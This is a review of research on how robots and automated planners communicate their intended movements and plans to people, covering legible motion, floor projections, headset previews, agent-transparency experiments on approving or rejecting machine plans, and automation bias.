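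Legibility also depends on where the observer is. Someone at the end of the table, looking along the row of cups, would hardly see a sideways curve. *Legibot* (2024) describes a service robot whose planner accounts for each person's position and the direction they face. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) note that most planners assume the observer sees the whole path. But an obstacle may hide part of it, and several people may each see a different part. Their planner scores only what each observer can see. Even so, a movement that is clear to one person may be ambiguous to the person opposite.

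Researchers have extended legibility from single movements to whole tasks. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) applies it to sequences of decisions in teams, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies it to task plans from standard planning software. For example, a robot making tea could fetch the teapot before the milk, because the milk could also be for coffee.

### Legibility in learned robot policies

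Many newer robots learn to move by imitating demonstrations, so they have no explicit cost function to adjust. One common method is a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts with random noise and refines it into a series of movements. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained one on paths labelled by legibility. A user can set the legibility anywhere from −1 (ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (very clear). In simulated reaching tasks, its motions at the top setting were about as legible as those of the best earlier method.

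In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) describe a system that chooses automatically between legible and efficient motion. It draws an ellipse around the route to the target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the robot exaggerates its movement to make its target clear. Otherwise, it takes an efficient path. The team left the original network unchanged and trained small add-on networks on the most legible fifth and the most efficient fifth of 200 demonstrations.

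In simulated scenes with two blocks close together, the system scored 0.70 for keeping away from the wrong block, against 0.52 for the unmodified network, but its efficiency fell from 0.67 to 0.43. An earlier system that always exaggerates scored 0.89 for keeping away but only 0.13 for efficiency. When the blocks were far apart, the new system's efficiency was 0.80, higher than either of the others. The new system also worked on a real robot arm, though it took about five seconds to generate a path. It can exaggerate only to distinguish its target from other objects it has detected, so if it misses the second block, it will take the ambiguous direct path.

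The score for keeping away from the wrong block measures the hand's distance from it, with early moments counting most. A hand that swung a metre to the side would score very well, but Dragan and Srinivasa's viewers lost confidence when a path became too exaggerated. Neither Shi's team nor Jacquet Crétides's has yet tested whether people watching these robots can name the goal sooner.

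## Floor projections, headsets and simulations for showing robot intent

A robot can use more than its movement to show where it is going. A forklift can project its path onto the floor, and a headset can draw a copy of a robot arm where the real arm will soon be. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and counted 172 separate signals. The robot itself gave 114 of them, either by moving or through lights, screens and projectors attached to it. Another 50 reached people through something they wore or held, usually a headset. The other eight came from equipment elsewhere in the room.

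More than half of the signals (94) were for observers, whose job is to watch the robot and take over if necessary, which makes them supervisors in the sense used here. Another 23 were for bystanders, who happen to be in the robot's way. The most common signals (75) showed the robot's next movements, while only 12 showed what it had detected around it, for example by outlining the objects it had recognised on a table. Those 12 are the most useful for finding gaps in the robot's world model.

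### Paths and warning zones on the floor

In *Spatial Augmented Reality as a Method for a Mobile Robot to Communicate*, Coovert, Lee and colleagues (2014) had a robot project arrows and a simplified map onto the floor in front of it. They tested the arrows in two pilot studies and then ran a field experiment. They concluded that people understood where the robot would go in the short, medium and long term. The field experiment took place in a hallway with traffic cones, according to *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021). In the patent application *Systems And Methods For Communicating Robot Intentions To Human Beings*, Coovert, Shindev and Sun (2014) describe one display for the whole task and another for the next few seconds. This division is sensible because a planner is more likely to revise the later part of a path.

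Coovert's team asked people what the robot was going to do, whereas Chadalavada (2016), in *Human Robot Interaction for Autonomous Systems in Industrial Environments*, looked at how people moved. He fitted an automated forklift with a projector that drew a green line for the truck's path and white lines around the floor space it would need. Thirteen people walked towards the truck, both when it went straight and when it made a sharp turn, and turned aside when they no longer felt comfortable. The truck moved at up to 0.6 metres a second.

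| | Projector off | Projector on |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which people turned aside, truck going straight | 1.40 m | 2.01 m |
| Distance at which people turned aside, truck turning | 1.45 m | 1.81 m |

People kept further from the truck when they could see its path, though Chadalavada had expected them to come closer. He suggests that this was because they could plan their own route earlier. If they were walking at 1.4 metres a second, the gap was closing at 2 metres a second, so the extra 61 centimetres on the straight path amounted to about 0.3 seconds. People also rated the truck higher on qualities such as predictability and reliability when the projector was on, by an average of 53 per cent when the truck went straight and 65 per cent when it turned.

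But every participant first met the truck with the projector off, so some of the improvement could be due to practice with the same truck on the same path. People may also avoid stepping on a brightly lit patch of floor regardless of what it means.

Chadalavada's other study, with 14 people, added coloured zones. A green zone covered the space the truck would need in the next five seconds, and a red zone covered the space it would need in the next two. At 0.6 metres a second, the truck travels 3 metres in five seconds and 1.2 metres in two. The truck slowed to 5 centimetres a second if its laser scanner detected someone in the green zone, and made an emergency stop if it detected someone in the red zone. Green is an odd colour for ground that a forklift is about to cross, because a newcomer could think it means the ground is safe to enter.

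For comparison, these 14 people also walked towards each other. They rated the truck with its projector about as highly as another person for communication. The differences were 0.14 and 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 7, far too small to mean anything in a group of this size, although Chadalavada describes the truck as doing better than a human on this measure. They rated the truck's reliability 1.0 points lower than a person's when they met it head-on and 1.57 lower at a crossing.

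The projected path was correct every time in both studies, so they don't show whether anyone would notice a wrong one.

### Arrows and lights

Projected arrows are easier to understand than lights. Hetherington and colleagues (2021) showed 229 people videos online of a mobile robot that signalled with projected arrows or flashing lights. People found the arrows more socially acceptable and, according to Pascher and colleagues, more understandable. A flashing light can show that a robot is about to turn left, but not whether it will turn in front of or behind the person watching. Wengefeld (2020) cites earlier work in which blinking lights were harder to understand than movement or speech.

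Lights can still help attract attention. In one experiment that Pascher and colleagues describe, LeMasurier's team compared several ways for a robot at an assembly bench to signal that it was about to move. A ring of lights on the arm, close to where the person was working, was the most noticeable and least confusing signal. In another, Aubert's team put small screens on three bins to show which one a robot would reach into next. The screens alone didn't significantly reduce how often the person and the robot got in each other's way, but combining them with clear arm movements worked better than either method alone. People busy with their own tasks may not look at a screen until something else draws their attention.

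Warehouses have also used lights in practice. Chadalavada notes that automated trucks have followed fixed paths and signalled turns with blinkers for decades. Workers can learn a fixed path, so a blinker is often enough, but a truck that chooses its own route is harder to predict. Forklift makers also sell warning lamps, such as Linde's BlueSpot, that project a spot of light on the floor ahead of the truck. The spot warns people round a corner that a truck is coming, but it doesn't show the truck's planned path.

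*But where are you going*, a paper on Amazon's research website, argues that a mobile robot's motion matters most to the people around it, but warns that the robot's safety system can override a carefully planned movement with an emergency stop. Such a stop would also override a projected path. A truck might project three metres of green line and then stop suddenly because its scanner had detected someone's foot.

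### Drone paths in a headset

A drone can't easily project its path onto the air, but a headset can draw the path for the person wearing it. Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, tested several designs on the Microsoft HoloLens, which overlays graphics on the wearer's view of the real world. Wei, in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, a set of seminar slides with the same title, describes four of them:

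- lines between the drone's waypoints, with its speed on each stretch and the times at which it would arrive and wait
- a large arrow along the drone's exact path
- a flying eye in place of the drone, which looked where the drone was going
- a radar-like display of the drone's position relative to the wearer

Sixty people took part, about 12 in each of five conditions. Several of the designs made people more efficient at their task than a baseline did, and people found the waypoint lines clearest. Only the lines gave times, which let people work out whether they could finish a job before the drone arrived. Pascher and colleagues report that some people who had the radar said they hardly needed it because they always faced the drone. A radar display would be more useful with several drones, or with one that often flew behind people.

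Walker's experiment measured how well people worked around a drone whose plan they could see, but participants were not asked to judge whether the plan was good.

### Judging whether an arm will hit something

Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned movements would hit any of the blocks on a table. Everyone judged the same 14 movements in three ways. Half of the movements led to a collision, but the participants didn't know how many did.

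In one condition, people watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they thought it was about to hit something. In the others, the arm stayed still and people saw the planned movement as a trail of blue arms, light at the start and dark at the end. They saw the trail either on a monitor, where they could rotate the view with a mouse and keyboard, or through a HoloLens, where it appeared over the real table and they could walk around it.

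| | Watching with a stop button | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Average time per movement | Not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 37.1 | 42.3 | 35.4 |

People did significantly better with the headset than with either of the other methods. The monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm with a finger on the button, even though people always watched the arm first and so had seen all 14 movements before they used the monitor.

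Because the percentage of correct judgements can hide a habit of giving the same answer every time, Rosen and colleagues also calculated sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of colliding movements she flags) − z(share of safe movements she flags)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.84 for 80 per cent and −0.84 for 20 per cent. A person who flags 80 per cent of the collisions and 20 per cent of the safe movements has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, a little below the average for people using the headset. Someone who flags both at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however many collisions they catch.

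People using the headset still misjudged about three of the 14 movements, compared with about five on the monitor. Collisions would also be much rarer in a working factory. Suppose a supervisor who catches 80 per cent of collisions and wrongly stops 20 per cent of safe movements checks 1,000 movements, of which 20 would cause a collision. She stops 16 of the 20 but also 196 safe ones, or about 12 safe movements for every dangerous one. She would probably become less willing to stop the robot, and would then miss more collisions. Rosen and colleagues didn't penalise mistakes of either kind, so the experiment doesn't show how people would weigh missed collisions against unnecessary stops when a mistake costs money or injures someone.

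*Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the 2019 paper, gives the time saved with the headset as 62 per cent. The 2019 paper corrects this to 38 per cent. The earlier version apparently divided the 7.4-second saving by the time taken with the headset, which gives 62 per cent, instead of the time taken with the monitor, which gives 38 per cent.

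### Why the headset worked better

The blocks hid one another, so nobody could check the whole path from a single position. Many participants found it awkward to move around the virtual scene with a mouse, and about a third said they liked being able to walk around the robot instead.

But the two previews also differed in how people saw the table. The monitor displayed it as a 3D cloud of points from a depth sensor near the robot, while people with the headset saw the actual table and blocks. A single sensor can't detect the far side of a block or anything hidden behind it, so the monitor's picture was probably incomplete. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a better viewpoint from the benefit of seeing the real table.

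The distinction matters because a plan that hits a block probably comes from a wrong world model. Rosen's team recorded the colliding movements in advance, but a working planner would normally avoid any block it knew about. A monitor that draws the planner's model would show the same error, while a supervisor wearing a headset would see the planned arm pass through a real block.

Each way of drawing the plan had a drawback. In early tests with an animated arm, people had to watch the loop several times. Showing every position at once looked cluttered and was too much for the headset's processor, and drawing only the hand's path would not have shown whether the elbow would hit something. The team settled on a trail of separate arms, which leaves the viewer to imagine the movement between them.

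The full system also lets a person set the robot's goal by moving a virtual gripper with her hands. She says "plan" to see a path and "move" to approve it, and the robot waits for her approval. She can also ask for another path, which will almost certainly be different because the planner has a random element, but won't necessarily be better. The experiment didn't include this step, so it only shows how well people can judge a plan, not improve one.

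### Simulated runs before an industrial robot moves

The monitor in Rosen's experiment is the closest of these previews to what factories use. Robot makers sell offline programming software, such as ABB's RobotStudio, in which a programmer builds a model of the robot and its surroundings and watches a program run before loading it onto the real machine. RobotStudio uses a copy of the software that controls the real robot, much as the Mars rover planners' simulator uses the rover's flight software. The programmer can check whether the arm reaches every point, how long a cycle takes and whether the arm hits anything in the model.

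The model can be wrong. If someone has moved a clamp five centimetres since an engineer measured it, the real arm may hit the clamp even though the simulated arm missed it. Programmers therefore also test a new program slowly on the real robot. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, last revised in 2025, specifies a manual mode for this, with a speed limit of 250 millimetres a second. The programmer holds an enabling switch, and the robot stops if she lets go. If she takes half a second to react, the arm moves up to 12.5 centimetres before it starts to brake.

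This slow test resembles the condition in which Rosen's participants watched the arm with a stop button, and they were right only 60 per cent of the time. But they were novices judging a cluttered table, whereas a programmer knows her own program and can run it again. She can also usually spend an hour checking it, because most factory robots repeat one program thousands of times. When a robot plans a new movement for every object, there is no plan to check until just before it moves, so a headset preview would have to let someone check the plan within seconds.

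Headset previews are still mostly research projects. Duke I3T Lab's *New Demonstration* (2026) describes a system that shows what a robot dog and a group of drones intend to do, but only the dog was a physical robot. Chadalavada considered headsets impractical for industry and chose a projector partly for that reason.

### Bright floors and misaligned headsets

How visible a projected line is depends on the light already on the floor. A projector that spreads 700 lumens over four square metres adds 175 lux (lumens per square metre). In a hall lit to 300 lux, the line is about 1.6 times as bright as the floor around it, which is easy to see. In sunlight of 50,000 lux, it is only 0.35 per cent brighter than the floor and effectively invisible.

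Faster trucks need longer projections to show the same number of seconds of travel. Chadalavada's truck needed three metres of floor to show five seconds, while one moving at 2 metres a second would need ten. The same light spread over a strip more than three times as long would be less than a third as bright. Chadalavada already had to tilt the projector to cover enough floor, which left an unlit gap directly in front of the truck. Wengefeld built a laser projector, which puts all its light into the lines it draws, and compared its visibility with an ordinary projector's. With either type, a pallet or a person can block the floor where the path should appear.

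A headset needs the robot's exact position to draw its planned movements in the right place. Rosen's participants saw the virtual arm in the right place only because someone had manually aligned a life-size virtual robot with the real one. If that alignment is off by an angle θ, a point r metres from the robot's base appears r × tan θ metres from its true position. An error of two degrees moves the hand of a fully stretched one-metre arm by 3.5 centimetres. The team also noticed the image drift by several centimetres over long periods of use. Errors of this size could hide a planned collision with a block, or show one when the arm would clear the block by three centimetres.

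The HoloLens also had a small field of view, so the wearer could see only part of a long movement at once. It drew the virtual arm in front of real objects even when the arm would pass behind them, which removed one of the main cues people use to judge depth.

Phones are cheaper than headsets but take up a hand. In a 2026 trial described in NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, 58 people viewed scenes in which a phone app overlaid a mobile robot's destination, route and safety zone. They then answered questions about obstacles, possible collisions and safe places to stand, and scored 86.5 per cent on average. Such questions test situation awareness better than asking people how well they think they understood. The university's announcement calls the result a significant improvement but mentions no group that answered without the overlays, so the score doesn't show how much the app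 helped.

### Several robots and people who can't object

Almost all the studies that Pascher and colleagues reviewed paired one robot with one person. On a busy warehouse floor, the displayed paths of several trucks could cross, and a worker would have to work out which path belonged to which truck and which truck would reach the crossing first. A headset could show her only the trucks coming her way, but everyone on the floor would need one. Everyone nearby, including visitors, can see a floor projection without any equipment.

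Most of those people can't reject the plan they see. A bystander who thinks a forklift is about to hit a shelf can get out of the way or shout, but she has no button to stop it. Chadalavada's red zone gave her a crude veto, since stepping into the zone stopped the truck. But she would have to walk into the path of a forklift and trust its scanner to detect her.

A robot could instead respond to what bystanders seem to want. *Bi-directional navigation intent communication using spatial augmented reality and eye-tracking glasses* (2020), a later study with a projecting forklift, tracked where people looked as they approached it. They looked mainly at the side of the truck they eventually passed on, so a truck that received their gaze data could move the other way. The researchers propose eye-tracking glasses as workplace safety equipment, which would again leave out visitors.

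*Your Way Or My Way* (2023) describes an augmented reality display that shows pedestrians both the robot's planned path and the path it predicts they will take. A pedestrian can check the prediction because she knows where she is going. If the display shows her turning left but she means to walk straight on, she knows the robot's plan is based on a wrong prediction and can wait for the robot to pass.

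## Experiments on whether showing the plan improves approval decisions

Most studies of path displays and projections measured whether people understood or liked what they saw. In other experiments, mostly with simulated military vehicles, people accepted or rejected a machine's plans, some of which were wrong. These experiments come closest to measuring whether a plan preview helps a supervisor stop bad plans.

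### Counting both kinds of mistake

Let H be the share of bad plans that a supervisor rejects, and F the share of good plans that she rejects. Her sensitivity, calculated as in Rosen's collision study, shows how well she tells the two apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A second measure, the criterion, shows how readily she approves plans of any kind:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is zero, she rejects good plans at the same rate as she approves bad ones. She approves more readily as c increases.

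Suppose she checks 1,000 plans, of which 100 are bad. The table compares her decisions without a preview and with two invented previews.

| | No preview | Preview A | Preview B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans rejected (H) | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Good plans rejected (F) | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 1.81 | 1.36 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1.20 |
| Bad plans stopped | 50 | 70 | 30 |
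| Good plans refused | 90 | 90 | 27 |
| Correct decisions | 86% | 88% | 90% |

Preview A is a real improvement, because she stops 20 more bad plans without refusing any more good ones. Preview B hardly helps her tell good plans from bad, but she approves plans much more readily with it. She lets 20 more bad plans through, but because most plans are good, she still makes the most correct decisions with preview B.

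With Preview B she refuses 63 fewer good plans, so it could still be worth having if approving a bad plan is less than about three times as harmful as refusing a good one. That might be true of a schedule for taking photographs, but not of a car pulling out in front of a cyclist.

### The plan, the reasons and the predicted outcome

Many of these experiments use the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014. Transparency here means how much a machine reveals about what it is doing and why. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key*, human-autonomy teaming variables, a review for Australia's defence department, sets out the model's three levels:

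- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasons, including constraints, risks and the trade-offs between alternatives.
- Level 3 covers the outcome it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

For the car behind the delivery truck, level 1 might be "pass the truck". Level 2 might add that the truck is parked and the oncoming lane is clear. Level 3 might add that the car expects to be back in its lane in eight seconds, give or take one.

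A path line covers parts of levels 1 and 3 but leaves out level 2. Chen and colleagues accepted that a display doesn't always need all three levels. They suggested that a person in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

In the experiments below, participants always saw the machine's proposed plan, and the researchers varied how much they added to it. The results therefore show whether adding reasons and predictions helps, but not whether seeing a plan is better than seeing none.

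### Choosing plans for several unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a second choice. Participants could accept plan A or reject it in favour of plan B.

Participants saw only the basic plans at the lowest level of transparency. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. The highest level also included uncertainty, such as a note that fog's effect on a vehicle's speed was unclear. Each participant completed eight missions at each level, and the agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight.

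The acceptance and rejection rates below are group averages from Bhaskara's review, so the d′ and c values calculated from them are approximate.

| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Bad plans rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The results fit the pattern of preview A, since people accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones. They took no longer and reported no more workload. Showing uncertainty along with the reasons did not significantly change how often people accepted good plans, but it led them to reject significantly more of the bad ones. The uncertainty information may have prompted them to check the agent's advice.

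The agent's explanations were always accurate. When its recommendations were wrong, it was because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, which participants received in separate messages. Participants could compare a true explanation with a message that contradicted the plan. A supervisor whose machine has misread the scene would have a harder job, because the explanation would be wrong too. Each participant saw only three bad plans at each level, so one decision changed their rejection rate by 33 percentage points.

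Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues used a similar arrangement for a base-defence task in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). According to a later paper, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), they found that decisions became more accurate without extra time or workload.

An earlier experiment by Stowers's team compared showing people reasons alone, reasons and predicted outcomes, or reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, people accepted good plans most often when they saw all three, but the team did not report whether the differences were significant. Users also rated the interface least usable when it showed uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) likewise reports that usability appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty, while performance rose. As with Koo's spoken messages, the version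 users like less may be more useful. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, add that showing uncertainty could reduce trust.

### More good plans accepted, but no more bad ones stopped

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues, mostly at the University of Western Australia, have run a series of larger experiments in which participants choose one of two unmanned vehicles for a search mission. Participants have to compare the vehicles on how soon each would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of each factor changes from mission to mission, and hazards on a vehicle's route can alter its scores. An aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as plan A.

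Suppose one vehicle would take 20 minutes to arrive and the other 26, but a storm on the first one's route adds 14 minutes. If the Recommender leaves out the storm, it scores the first vehicle at 20 minutes instead of 34 and may recommend it. The most detailed display shows each score as a bar, with a symbol for every hazard in the calculation. Here the bar would have no storm symbol, but the map would still show the storm, so a careful person can find the mistake by comparing the bar with the map.

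In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave everyone the final scores and showed half of the participants how the Recommender had calculated them. In the other two studies below, the basic display showed little more than the plan and the importance of each factor. Arrows show the change from the less detailed display to the more detailed one.

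| | Gegoff and colleagues | *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Tatasciore's first 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 193 | 131 | 73 |
| Recommender's reliability | 65% or 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Good plans accepted | 88% → 94% | 86% → 91% | 88% → 92% |
| Bad plans rejected | No significant change | 72% → 73% | No significant change |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 → 13.5 s | 11.7 → 10.7 s | No significant change |
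| Workload | 57.6 → 53.0 out of 100 | 4.5 → 4.2 out of 10 | Not compared |

Gegoff's team used a stricter test for good plans, in which participants also had to say correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The team added this requirement because the Recommender sometimes made a mistake but still chose the right vehicle.

In the 2024 study, sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, so people became better at telling good plans from bad. But almost all of the improvement came from accepting good plans. In 100 missions, the more detailed display would save a person from refusing about four of the 75 good plans, but she would still approve about seven of the 25 bad ones. The criterion rose from 0.25 to 0.39. (The paper gives c with the opposite sign, and one of its tables swaps the two acceptance rates.)

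Approval decisions did not improve when the plans were bad. Given the number of participants and how much they varied, this result is hard to reconcile with a true rise of more than about six percentage points, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

The same study allows a rough comparison with having no machine plan. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, participants chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. With its advice, they did about as well using the basic display and chose correctly between 86 and 87 per cent of the time using the detailed one. People were still learning during the practice missions, so the benefit of the advice may have been smaller than these figures suggest.

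In Gegoff's experiment, people with the more detailed display rejected 76 per cent of bad plans when the Recommender was 65 per cent reliable, but only 65 per cent when it was 90 per cent reliable. At the higher reliability, people with the less detailed display rejected about as many, 67 per cent. Gegoff's team suspects that people checked the details less carefully when the advice was usually right. But the team didn't track where people looked, so they may instead have read the details without understanding them.

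The extra detail did help people use the less reliable Recommender. With the less detailed display, they accepted fewer good plans from it than from the more reliable one, but this gap was no longer significant with the more detailed display. A detailed explanation can therefore help people accept good plans from a machine with a poor record, but it doesn't stop them from accepting bad ones.

### Letting people ask for more detail

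People who ask for an explanation might read it more carefully than people who get one automatically. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. In some missions the students got a fixed level of detail, and in others they could choose between low and high.

Participants chose the detailed version in only 41 per cent of missions, although it took no extra time and added no clutter. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they thought were difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice didn't improve their decisions, and it increased their workload in the first experiment.

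The first experiment also produced a result close to preview B. People agreed with the Recommender more readily with fixed high detail than with fixed low detail (the criterion rose from 0.30 to 0.48), but their ability to tell when it was wrong (sensitivity) didn't change significantly.

Tatasciore's team thought that switching between low and high detail from one mission to the next might have stopped people from learning to use the detailed display, so in the second experiment they gave each version its own block of 50 missions. People again accepted more good plans with the high-detail display, but their decisions were no more accurate overall.

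### Reasons and predicted outcomes

The effect of showing predictions is more relevant to path displays than the effect of showing reasons, but few experiments separate the two. Gegoff's more detailed display officially added level 3 information (predictions), but most of the addition was the arithmetic behind the scores, which is also a kind of reason. The highest level in Mercado's experiment added uncertainty about the outcome, so its success doesn't show that a prediction displayed without uncertainty would help.

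Two experiments in Bhaskara's review come closer to testing whether showing the plan improves approval decisions. In one, Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) had people monitor a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. The researchers paused the simulation and asked about the robot's status, its reasons and the outcomes it predicted. People who saw both reasons and predicted outcomes scored higher on questions about those two topics than people who saw only reasons. Also showing uncertainty did not improve scores further.

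But someone could answer a question about the robot's predictions by reading them off the display, even if the predictions were wrong. The participants also had no plans to approve or reject.

Wright and colleagues (2015) had people choose routes for a team of soldiers, and in one experiment the team included a robot that used fuel. People used less fuel when the display gave reasons for its assessment of each route. Those who also saw a prediction of how each route would affect the mission's total resources used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons. There was no such difference in battery use, or in resource use in an experiment without the robot. This suggests that predictions may not always help, but the evidence comes from only one of several measures.

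Adding information to an explanation can also undo its benefit. In another experiment that Bhaskara reviews, people guided a convoy while an agent proposed route changes. They approved fewer bad changes when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When the agent also gave the time of the report, approvals of bad changes rose again. The researchers thought this extra detail made the situation more ambiguous.

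Wright (2016), in *Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming and Its Effect on Complacent Behavior*, found that people who had more information about their surroundings rejected more of the agent's suggestions, whatever reasons it gave. A second source of information may therefore make people question a plan more than a longer explanation would, but this is only useful if most of the extra rejections are of bad suggestions.

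### Telling people how confident the machine is

A display could also show how likely the plan is to be right. In the 2024 study, about half of the participants saw whether the Recommender was "highly" confident (right 90 per cent of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60 per cent of the time). They rejected 74 per cent of bad plans with the lower rating, but only 64 per cent of those with the higher one. They also accepted more good plans when the rating was higher. Overall, they did no better than people who saw no confidence rating.

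Participants could use the rating to tell when to be suspicious of the plan, but not to tell what was wrong with it. An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, which the 2024 paper discusses, was more encouraging. Pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft were less likely to follow an aid's bad advice when they could see its current confidence. But when the aid reported low confidence, it was right only a quarter of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting its advice in those cases, and many did, including when the advice was correct.

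### What the reviews count as accuracy

Reviews of this research are fairly positive. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites three reviews, including one by van de Merwe and colleagues from 2022, as evidence that transparency can make decisions more accurate without slowing them or adding workload. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's experiments and reached a similar conclusion, also finding faster decisions, lower workload and higher trust.

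"More accurate" in these summaries can mislead readers who want to know whether a preview prevents accidents. In the 2024 study, it meant that people rejected fewer good plans. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency made people reject fewer bad plans and become worse at telling good plans from bad ones. Mercado's large improvement with bad plans is therefore closer to an exception than to the usual result.

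Mercado's result may differ because the errors came from a different source. His participants had a separate message to compare with the plan, whereas Loft's had to notice a missing symbol or a wrong number in an otherwise convincing chart. The basic display in the Loft experiments also came with all the facts needed to solve the problem, so people already caught most bad plans. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

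*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 87 studies, finds a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. This indirectly supports previews, since a preview that improves situation awareness might also improve decisions. But skilled people may be better at both, and knowing what a machine predicts is only part of knowing what will happen.

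### Frequent errors and inexperienced supervisors

The Recommender in the 2024 study was wrong in a quarter of missions, and Mercado's agent was wrong in three out of eight. Even in Gegoff's more reliable condition, the Recommender gave faulty information in about one mission in ten. Researchers need frequent errors to measure rejection rates in a session of two or three hours, but a supervisor at work may see hundreds of good plans between bad ones and get into the habit of approving them, which is a separate problem.

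Participants in the Loft experiments also learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right, so they had a much better chance to judge its reliability than a remote assistant who never hears what happened after answering a request. They could also reject plan A by choosing plan B, which was always right when plan A was wrong. A supervisor who rejects a car's proposed path may have to devise another, which gives her a stronger reason to approve the proposed one.

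Most participants were students, averaging about 20 years old in several studies, and the worst consequence of a mistake was a smaller bonus. Experts might know which details to check, or they might have learned to skip them. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues instead recruited 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. Navigators can draw on their own knowledge of how ships behave, which a student cannot do after 20 practice missions.

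## Why supervisors approve bad plans, and what reduces it

A supervisor who rarely sees a bad plan may start to feel that checking is pointless. She may also be short of time, influenced by the proposal she is checking, or confident that someone else will catch a mistake. These causes need different remedies. For example, giving a supervisor more time won't help if she has stopped checking.

### Following an aid against the instruments

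Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students did a simplified flying task, following a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right.

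The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 3 per cent. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, or 65 per cent, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Following a wrong instruction is more like approving a bad plan than missing an event is, but the 65 per cent has no comparison group because students without the aid received no instructions.

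The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. These totals support keeping the aid, but they don't show the new errors that came with it.

The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when 94 per cent were. So they often obeyed it even though they believed it was wrong almost one time in five. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This doesn't prove that the feeling caused the errors, because students who had stopped checking may have explained their behaviour that way afterwards.

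Professional pilots can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. The pilots may have been afraid of ignoring a real fire, but they said afterwards that the warning alone wasn't enough and that leaving the engine running would have been safer.

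In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. They attribute much of the problem to people shifting their attention away from whatever the machine usually handles, especially when they have other work to do. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

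A supervisor may approve a bad plan because she doesn't look at the camera picture, because she looks but doesn't take in what it shows, or because she notices that it contradicts the plan but decides that the machine must be right. Putting the camera picture next to the plan would help in the first case but not necessarily in the other two.

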